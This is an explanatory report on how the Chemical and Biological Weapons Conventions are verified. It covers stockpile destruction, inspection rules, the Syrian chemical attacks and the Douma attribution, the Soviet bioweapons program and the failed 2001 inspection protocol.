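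When a shipment arrived at the destruction plant, inspectors recounted the weapons and could tag individual ones for sampling, to confirm that they contained what the inventory listed. They then followed the weapons through the plant, in person and with monitoring instruments. They had the right to see how much agent went in, how the plant destroyed it and what came out. They could also watch workers mutilate the empty metal casings, which a government might otherwise have refilled.

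Verifying the destruction of chemical weapons was simpler than the accounting that IAEA inspectors do, because sarin needs no further inspection once it has been incinerated.

### The result, the delays and the bill

On 7 July 2023, workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes. An American official quoted by Israel National News said this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

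Eight states declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together about 94% of the total. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria had the rest.

The United States and Russia, the two large owners of chemical weapons, were both more than five years late in destroying their stockpiles. The treaty gave them until April 2007 and allowed extensions to April 2012 at the latest. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60%. Russia finished in September 2017. In the United States, people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado objected to incinerators, and Congress made the Army develop other methods for those sites. The Kentucky plant did not start operating until 2019.

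The two countries with the largest stockpiles were not penalized for missing a deadline that the treaty had presented as absolute. In December 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the states that were behind schedule continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. This was still probably the right decision, since both countries were admitting inspectors and destroying weapons every month, and suspending their treaty rights would have put that cooperation at risk.

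In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to destroy its chemical weapons by 1994 for about $1.7 billion. The final bill was roughly $40 billion, or about $1.4 million per tonne. Verification cost far less. If the OPCW's whole budget had stayed at its 2019 level throughout the 26 years, it would total about €1.8 billion.

The treaty requires each country that owns chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who verify the destruction. Russia could not easily afford this in the 1990s, and Western governments paid for part of its program. The United States spent about $1 billion on a single Russian plant, at Shchuchye near the Urals. The Montreal Protocol's fund had similarly helped developing countries with their costs, but in Russia's case the donors were paying for a former enemy to disarm.

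### Inspecting the chemical industry

Routine inspections are stricter for chemicals with fewer peaceful uses.

| Group | Examples | Sites open to inspection | Notice and maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | The few facilities a state may run, with no more than 1 tonne in total | Set for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas that have some commercial uses | Those handling more than 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours; up to 96 hours on site |
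| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours; up to 24 hours on site |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of unlisted products | In general, those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours; up to 24 hours on site |

The OPCW inspects each Schedule 2 site once, then sets the frequency of later visits according to the risk the site poses. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, a computer picks sites at random, with weights for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each site. At all these plants, inspectors mainly check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They compare production with the state's declaration and may take samples. They have a right to see relevant records at Schedule 2 sites, but need the host state's agreement to see them at the others.

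The treaty also limits inspections of the last two groups. Across both, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 40 sites can therefore get five inspections a year, or about one per site every eight years. A country with 1,000 sites would get 53 under the formula, but the ceiling cuts this to 20, or one per site every 50 years. If sites were chosen purely at random, a given site in that country would have about an 18% chance of being inspected in a decade.

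So the countries with the largest industries get the thinnest inspection coverage. This matters most for unlisted chemicals, because some of the plants that make them can switch products quickly, and a few could produce ingredients for weapons. No routine industry inspection is known to have exposed a weapons program. There may have been none at the sites inspectors visited, but a government that wanted a few kilograms of nerve agent would be unwise to make it at a declared commercial plant.

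### Challenge inspections

For hidden sites, the treaty relies on challenge inspections, which can cover both declared and undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse one. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. Inspectorates elsewhere often need a majority vote to act against a suspect, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless this larger majority votes to stop it.

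For an undeclared site, the timetable runs from the moment the inspectors reach the country's point of entry.

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The state learns which site the inspectors will visit |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the proposed boundary or suggests another |
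| Within 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | The state lets them inside, for up to 84 hours |

A state that uses every permitted delay has about five days between being notified of an inspection and having to let inspectors inside. During that time, inspectors can take air and soil samples around the site's boundary and check trucks as they leave, but they may not search people or private cars. These checks would make it hard to empty a factory full of nerve agent, but someone could carry a few grams out of a laboratory in a pocket.

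Once inspectors are inside a site, the rules on "managed access" let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, switch off computers, or limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is not related to chemical weapons. The host may also restrict laboratory tests to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, so the tests may miss a suspected poison that is not on a schedule.

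No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that in March 2026 France joined other states in a milder step, a formal request for clarification. The state that receives such a request has ten days to answer in writing, and the process does not include an on-site visit.

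States have held back partly because a failed inspection could be worse than none. If the suspect moved the evidence in time, it could present the empty building as proof of innocence. The accuser must also explain its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities, and it might have to pay for the inspection if the Council decides it abused the procedure. The accused might then demand to see one of the accuser's military sites. The United States has publicly accused Iran and Russia of breaching the convention but has never demanded an inspection of either. It has also weakened its standing to do so, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security.

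States have instead asked for improvised missions. The OPCW lists operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Except in Syria, these missions helped governments that wanted to know what had poisoned people, or might poison them, in their own territory. Such help is useful, but it does not give inspectors access to the laboratory of the state that made the poison.

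A sudden request for a challenge inspection would also meet practical obstacles. In May 2025, 51 parties had not named the airports or other points where inspectors should enter, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The OPCW employs inspectors for at most seven years, so it loses experienced staff, although it has been able to rehire former inspectors since late 2024. It trains for challenge inspections every year, which may help to deter cheating, but the longer parties go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request will seem.

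### Why nearly every country joined

The convention had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties.

Destruction was easier to agree on because chemical weapons were of little use to the strongest armies. Gas drifts with the wind, and troops with masks and suits can fight through it, though more slowly. States with nuclear weapons did not need gas as a deterrent. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The treaty therefore required its two most important members to finish what they had already decided to do.

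The chemical industry supported the inspections, though it could have blocked them. Companies disliked being associated with poison gas, and their representatives helped negotiators write rules that protected trade secrets. Firms also risked losing sales if their countries did not join, because from April 2000 parties could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. The main American trade association warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it entered into force. The drug industry was much less willing to accept inspections under the biological treaty.

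For Schedule 3 chemicals, a buyer outside the treaty only has to certify that it will use them peacefully and not pass them on. The restrictions are therefore milder than the ozone treaty's trade ban. They were probably enough to get governments with no strong view about chemical weapons to join, but Egypt has still not joined, again citing Israel's nuclear status.

Members also benefit from belonging to the OPCW. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points to its support for peaceful chemistry, and a member threatened with chemical attack can ask for protective equipment and medical help. Equal treatment of members may have mattered more, since many governments resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers.

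### What the total leaves out

The 72,304 tonnes include only stockpiles that governments had declared by July 2023, and SpaceWar noted at the time that some states probably still had secret reserves. Libya declared a stockpile in 2004, but Muammar Gaddafi kept back shells filled with mustard gas, which the new government found and declared after he fell in 2011. Syria's new rulers have made similar disclosures, and in July 2026 the OPCW's Council approved plans to destroy part of a newly declared stock there, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*. In both countries, inspectors gained access to the hidden weapons only after the government that hid them had lost power. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

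The total also excludes the shells that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War and is still recovering. Parties need not declare weapons that they buried on their own land before 1977 and that remain buried, or weapons that they dumped at sea before 1985.

Destroying declared stockpiles does not stop a state from making new chemical weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time, so states did not have to report making them to the industry inspectors, although the general-purpose criterion already banned their use as weapons. In 2019 the parties agreed to add four entries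 to Schedule 1, the first they had ever added, with three of them covering Novichok-type agents. These agents are now subject to the rules on declaration and inspection, but only at facilities that a state chooses to declare.

North Korea matters most among the states outside the treaty. South Korea's defense ministry has estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors have no right to look for them.

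## Chemical attacks in Syria and the power to name the attacker

Syria was also not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 21 August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. Most estimates put the dead at several hundred, while the US government counted 1,429. UN investigators were already in Damascus to look into earlier allegations, and within a month they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets contained sarin. Under their mandate, they could not say who had fired the rockets.

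### Disarming Syria during a civil war

The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria agreed to join the convention and hand over its chemical weapons to avert the strikes (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). In September 2013 the Security Council backed the deal with Resolution 2118, which gave inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site or person they had grounds to consider important. On paper, this was a much stronger right than a challenge inspection, which has built-in delays. The resolution also promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the terms, but the Council would have had to vote again to impose them, and Russia, Syria's ally, could have vetoed them.

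The OPCW and the UN first had to settle who would lead the mission. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalled that he wanted his organization to lead while the UN handled transport and security, and that the UN wanted the reverse. They agreed to run the mission jointly, under a coordinator who reported to both. More than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a trust fund for the mission.

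Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships collected them from the port of Latakia, and the last load left in June 2014, a few months late. No country wanted to destroy the most dangerous chemicals on its own soil, so an American crew neutralized about 600 tonnes aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. This was a remarkable result in the middle of a war, although the threat of bombing contributed at least as much as the treaty.

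### The attacks continue

Before the last ship sailed, reports came in of helicopters dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held villages. Syria had not declared any chlorine as a weapon, but these barrels plainly were weapons under the general-purpose criterion.

In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators could compare samples from the town with Syria's own sarin ingredient only because Syria had surrendered its stockpile in 2014. Both contained the same telltale impurities, so Syria had either kept back some of its old material or made more in the same way.

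OPCW specialists also kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, including traces of nerve agents that Syria had never mentioned. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times without closing the gaps. On 12 December 2024, four days after Assad fell, the OPCW's director-general told its Executive Council that Syria had still not declared its full program after 11 years of effort, according to AlchemPro (2024).

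The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed 98% of them to the government. The OPCW found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in about 20 cases, because it investigated far fewer attacks and applied stricter rules of evidence.

### Who was allowed to say what

Four bodies investigated attacks in Syria, and only two of them could name a culprit.

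| Body | Active | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's investigators | 2013 | Whether anyone had used chemical weapons |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | Whether anyone had used chemical weapons |
| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–2017 | Who had used them |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | From 2019 | Who had used them, in cases that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed and the joint mechanism had not settled |

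The Security Council created the joint mechanism unanimously, with Russia's vote. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples from people on the rebel side. The investigators had indeed not visited the site, which was a real weakness, but the impurities in the sarin would have been very hard to fake. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the mechanism's mandate, and the mechanism closed.

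Analysts whom the OPCW consulted noticed that reports of chemical attacks rose in early 2018, soon after the mechanism ended. The government also began a major offensive around then, so the timing is only weak evidence that the mechanism's end caused the rise.

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. Decisions of substance there require two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. On 27 June 2018 a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria; 71 votes were needed. Russia argued that the members had exceeded their powers under the convention, and it has refused to recognize the resulting team ever since. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that several delegations raised the organization's role in identifying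 perpetrators again in November 2025.

The new team could not investigate the 2013 Ghouta attack, the deadliest chemical attack of the war, because the Fact-Finding Mission, which did not exist at the time, had never examined it. None of the four bodies has formally identified who fired the rockets.

### How investigators reconstructed the Douma attack

Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta when surrender talks broke down on 6 April 2018. The next evening, two gas cylinders hit apartment buildings there. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded in March 2019 that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas. It had no power to name the attacker, though Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* noted that details at the scene seemed consistent with the cylinders having been dropped from an aircraft, and that there were signs of tampering.

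The attribution team worked on the case for two years and concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders (OPCW, 2023). The first ruptured on a roof and killed 43 people in the building below. The second broke through the roof of an empty apartment and leaked slowly.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, and the Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the first building until two weeks after the attack, so chemists looked for compounds that the gas leaves behind. One of them, tetrachlorophenol, has four chlorine atoms. Household bleach can add up to three chlorine atoms to the chemicals found in concrete, but adding the fourth takes chlorine gas at high concentration. A laboratory found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the first cylinder. Debris from across the street contained only compounds with one or two chlorine atoms, and a sample from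 20 meters away had no reportable amount of any of these compounds. One would expect this pattern if gas spread out from the cylinder, although the comparison includes only two street samples.

*Munitions.* The cylinders sat in metal cradles with tail fins and small wheels, which would have helped a crew push them out of a cargo bay. From the damage at the second building, experts estimated that the cylinder there hit at a vertical speed of 50 to 60 meters per second. They simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and concluded that it fell at least 140 meters, with too little forward speed for an airplane to have dropped it. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls 140 meters lands at √(2 × 9.8 × 140), or about 52 meters per second. If the cylinder had fallen from the taller building next door, about 15 meters higher, it would have landed at only 17 meters per second.

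Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Observers' records show five Mi-8 or Mi-17 helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase, 32 km away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and five circling over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The flight from Dumayr to Douma takes 8 to 15 minutes. The rebels had no aircraft, and the team found no sign of planes from the American-led coalition.

The team assessed statements from 66 witnesses. It gave anonymous accounts from 55 survivors, rescuers and others to a toxicologist who had never worked on the case. The toxicologist judged the symptoms consistent with a sudden, very large dose of chlorine.

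The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which UN commissions of inquiry also use. This is well below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team could not establish whether one helicopter or two had dropped the cylinders, or who had given the order. Two sources said that a Syrian commander, Souheil al-Hassan, had requested chlorine munitions that evening, but the team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it.

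The evidence that the helicopter was Syrian is less direct than the rest. Russia flew the same type in Syria and had forces at the same airbase. The team relied on a squadron assigned to al-Hassan's troops at Dumayr, on two earlier chlorine attacks it had traced to the Syrian air force, and on the lack of conclusive evidence that anyone else had flown the helicopters over Douma that evening. That seems enough to meet the "reasonable grounds" standard, but a defense lawyer would challenge it strongly.

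### The Russian and Syrian objections

Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, had staged the attack with Western help. In their account, someone carried the cylinders into the buildings, spread bleach and brought in the bodies of people who had died elsewhere.

To stage the attack, people would have had to carry both cylinders, each weighing nearly 300 kg with its fittings, up narrow staircases under heavy shelling, then apply bleach in different strengths to imitate a drifting gas. Wood from the two buildings also contained a pair of compounds that chlorine gas forms in conifer wood, a reaction chemists learned of only through the Douma investigation. The team asked both governments for evidence of staging and received none.

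Russia also changed its account. Two days after the attack, its officers reported finding no trace of chemical weapons in Douma. By May 2019, Russia no longer contested that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and disputed only how they got there.

It also argued that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 meters over towns, for fear of ground fire, while the damage indicated a drop from under 1,000 meters. The team replied that the helicopters had flown after sunset and that the rebels' captured anti-aircraft missiles were no longer in use.

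The rebels in Douma negotiated their surrender the morning after the gas attack. People who knew about the talks told investigators that the suffering of civilians after the attack was a major factor in the decision to surrender. Both governments nevertheless called a chemical attack militarily pointless.

Syria never let the attribution team visit Douma, despite Resolution 2118. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed the cylinders. Investigators had to work from the samples, measurements and photographs that the Fact-Finding Mission had brought back.

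### The leaked documents

The more awkward challenge came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 someone leaked an "Engineering Assessment" by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, which found it more probable that people had placed both cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks later published emails and other documents showing that a second inspector had objected to managers' edits to an early draft report on Douma. According to these documents, the chlorine compounds were present only in tiny amounts, and toxicologists consulted in 2018 had doubted that chlorine could have caused such rapid foaming at the mouth.

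The OPCW at first responded mostly on procedural grounds. It said that Henderson's paper dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and passed it to the new attribution team. An internal inquiry in 2020 found that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis was complete, but these findings did not show that the two men were wrong.

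The 2023 report finally addressed Henderson's engineering argument. He had assumed that a helicopter would drop the first cylinder from at least 500 meters. From that height it should have gone through the roof, and because it had not, he concluded that someone had put it there. The team's experts pointed out that he gave no reason for the 500 meters, so his figures were just as consistent with a lower drop.

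Henderson also thought the second cylinder could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The hole was 166 cm long, and the cylinder in its cradle originally measured 167.5 cm. But the impact had bent the fins, which shortened the assembly to about 150 cm.

These answers are convincing, as is the agreement between three independent kinds of evidence: the chemistry, the damage and the flight records. The OPCW still handled the dispute badly. It did not publish the dissent with a technical reply in 2019, which gave critics almost four years to present the documents as evidence of a cover-up. Outsiders also have to take some of the evidence on trust, because the team kept many sources' identities confidential.

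### What the findings cost Syria

Only the member states could find Syria in breach of the convention, and they moved slowly. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference of all members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

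No member had received this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic, which is fair, since Syria lost one vote among 193. In 2023 the conference also recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment, but left the decision to each government.

Russia and China vetoed a Security Council proposal in 2014 to refer the whole war to the International Criminal Court, which Syria never joined, and in February 2017 they vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reported that the OPCW's director-general presented the Douma findings to the Council in 2023, but the Council took no action. Also in 2023, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the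 Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it because he was head of state when it was issued. Judges issued another after he lost power, but he lives in Russia.

Governments that wanted to use force did not wait for investigators to name the attacker. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after Khan Shaykhun. American, British and French forces bombed Syrian sites a week after Douma, nearly five years before the OPCW named the Syrian air force. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the Douma strikes, but the Syrian government had by then won most of the war, so it is hard to attribute the decline to either the bombing or the prospect of being named.

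### Access after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites needed checking, about four times as many as Assad had declared. By October 2025 it had sent teams five times, and they had found evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a site Assad had never declared, according to a UK government statement. That month the Executive Council approved a faster procedure for destroying any remaining weapons where inspectors found them.

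In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of hidden chemical munitions had been found. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

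Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after the director-general reported that Syria had completed every step the Council had demanded. Without waiting for that report, the members adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore the rights in light of "any progress made" and specified that this set no precedent. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that the Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The decision was sensible because the new government had not carried out the attacks and the inspectors needed its help.

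### A quarter of the budget missing

The OPCW gained this access just as it ran short of money. In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, its new director-general, told members that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget had not arrived. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the United States, the biggest contributor, which had not paid its full share for 2026. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, puts the unpaid sum at about €20 million (*禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026). Dallafior said she had ordered every branch of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December to take stock and review the plans for 2027. The pause could halt work on destroying weapons in Syria.

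The American funding limits are hard to reconcile with the country's stated interests. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had described two non-proliferation agencies facing these limits as directly advancing US national security. Withholding the money carries little immediate penalty for the United States, because under the convention a member loses its vote over unpaid dues only when it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years.

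## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has a staff of four, while the OPCW employs several hundred people even when it is short of money. The Convention binds 189 countries (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

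### What the convention bans and what it leaves out

Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless the type and amount are justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or testing protective equipment. This test covers even organisms that nobody has made yet, and the drafters of the chemical treaty later borrowed it for their general-purpose criterion. Parties also give up equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins as weapons. The list of forbidden acts leaves out use in war, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned.

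The convention does not oblige parties to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors, and it created no agency. In 1969 Britain proposed letting the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this out of the text they agreed on in 1971. The United States had already renounced biological weapons under President Nixon, so it gave up nothing more by joining the treaty and did not insist on inspections.

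A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Only Russia has formally complained to the Council. In 2022, it alleged that the United States was backing weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Other governments called this disinformation, as Bijl, Cürük and Ding recount in *The INTENT Framework*, a 2025 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Russia proposed an investigation, but only Russia and China voted for it. A complaint against Russia would face a Russian veto.

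Since 1987 parties have also made a political commitment, which is not legally binding, to report each year on their biodefense work, high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In recent years about half of them have submitted reports, and nobody checks the reports for accuracy.

The four staff members in Geneva collect these reports and organize meetings, and one of their posts expires in 2027. The convention's entire 2019 budget, including meetings, was about $1.4 million, roughly a fiftieth of the OPCW's. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the unit has to look for donors to fund extra work, such as helping African governments carry out the treaty.

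### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and was one of three governments that kept its official copies, but in the same years it was expanding its own biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an agency the government had created to look like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The program's staff prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

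In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation under the convention, received the same answer and had no way to verify it. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible.

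Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden showed that people had inhaled the spores. If anyone had had the right to send investigators in 1979, they could probably have settled the matter within weeks.

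The wider program came to light in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four institutes. Their hosts kept some rooms shut and denied everything, but the visits still produced evidence. At one site, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, which the WHO allowed at only two laboratories, both elsewhere.

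In 1992, Alibek left for the United States, and Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia then let American and British visitors into civilian sites, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Wasil and colleagues see the case as a failure of self-reporting. It was also a failure of espionage, since for 15 years Western intelligence agencies missed most of a program with dozens of sites.

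### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet revelations helped persuade the parties to negotiate a protocol with inspections. Talks began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a complete compromise text of about 200 pages.

Each state would have declared its biodefense programs, its highest-security laboratories, its larger vaccine plants and some other sites that worked with dangerous agents. A new organization, structured much like the OPCW, would have visited declared sites chosen at random, making no more than 120 visits a year worldwide. Each visit would have lasted about two days, with two weeks' notice, and the host state would have decided how much the visitors saw.

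The text provided for two kinds of investigation into suspected cheating, one for an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak and one for a suspect facility. A majority of the organization's council would have had to vote in favor before inspectors could enter a facility. This made facility investigations much weaker than the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which need no such vote.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the text and that no amount of redrafting would change this.

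His main argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats, because inspectors could not tell from a short visit whether a vaccine plant had made something else the month before. A clean report might then create false confidence. Supporters replied that the visits were meant to keep the declarations accurate, not to uncover secret plants. An undeclared production hall would need explaining if anyone found it, and the investigations would deal with real suspicions.

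The United States also worried that inspections would expose its companies' trade secrets. The risk is greater for a drug firm than for a chemical firm, because a drug firm's most valuable asset may be a microbe that fits in a vial. This is a strong argument against letting inspectors take samples freely, but a weak one against a two-day visit during which the host controls access.

Another worry was that visitors to biodefense laboratories would learn which diseases American troops could not be protected against. Critics answered that other countries would find such secrecy suspicious. That September the New York Times revealed several secret American projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, for about $1.6 million, to see whether a terrorist could do the same. The plant made only harmless bacteria. American officials considered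 the project defensive and legal, but they would probably not have accepted that explanation from Iran. The plant also supported Mahley's main argument, because nobody outside had noticed it.

On balance the protocol would have done little against a plant of that size, but more against a second Biopreparat, whose managers would have had to hide dozens of large sites or lie about them every year and face random visits. The United States got most of the blame for the collapse, but several developing countries disliked the text too, because it left Western export controls in place. Nobody knows whether they would have signed. The negotiating group has not met since, although its mandate has never formally ended.

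### Why germs are harder to check than chemicals

Chemical inspectors can weigh a stockpile as it is destroyed, but this makes little sense for biological agents that can be regrown. Bacteria that double every half hour increase about a millionfold in ten hours, as long as their food lasts. A government could destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it afterward from a single tube kept in a freezer.

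Finding a fermenter is weak evidence of a weapons program, because makers of vaccines, yogurt and insecticides all use them. A positive sample may not prove much either. Sarin does not occur in nature, but anthrax bacteria live in soil on every inhabited continent, and vaccine researchers keep them legally.

Small amounts also matter more with biological weapons. In autumn 2001 someone mailed a few grams of anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, mailed them. If so, the spores came from a legal laboratory. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

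So the legality of a culture often depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The chemical treaty has the same difficulty, but it adds lists of chemicals and limits on quantities, which the biological treaty lacks. Parties to the biological treaty have also disagreed about what counts as a biological agent. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of releasing a crop-eating insect from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the convention did not cover insects.

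Bijl and colleagues suggest grading laboratories so that nobody has to prove intent. Inspectors would score each site from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency. The average score would place the site in one of four tiers. Tier 4 could justify a formal investigation, while a lower tier would let a government fix problems without being accused of making weapons.

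The scheme is a sensible way to find dangerous laboratories, but it could be poor at finding weapons because it averages the scores. A secret military laboratory with disciplined staff and excellent paperwork might score 4 for technical risk, 4 for transparency and 1 for each of the others, an average of 2.5. An underfunded university laboratory doing harmless research with sloppy records might score 2, 3, 3 and 3, an average of 2.75, and so look worse. Letting any single 4 trigger a closer look would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. The scheme would also need trained auditors and a body to send them, and Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the convention has neither.

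### Investigating attacks and unexplained outbreaks

If someone used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General could investigate. The General Assembly set up this mechanism in the late 1980s, after Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can then send experts from a list that governments nominated. The Security Council doesn't vote on the decision, so no country can veto it.

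The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged attacks has no inspectorate of its own, and a government can refuse to let the team in. It covers only the use of weapons, so teams cannot investigate a laboratory merely suspected of making them. Secretaries-general have sent teams after reports of chemical attacks, most recently to Syria in 2013, but never after a report of a biological attack.

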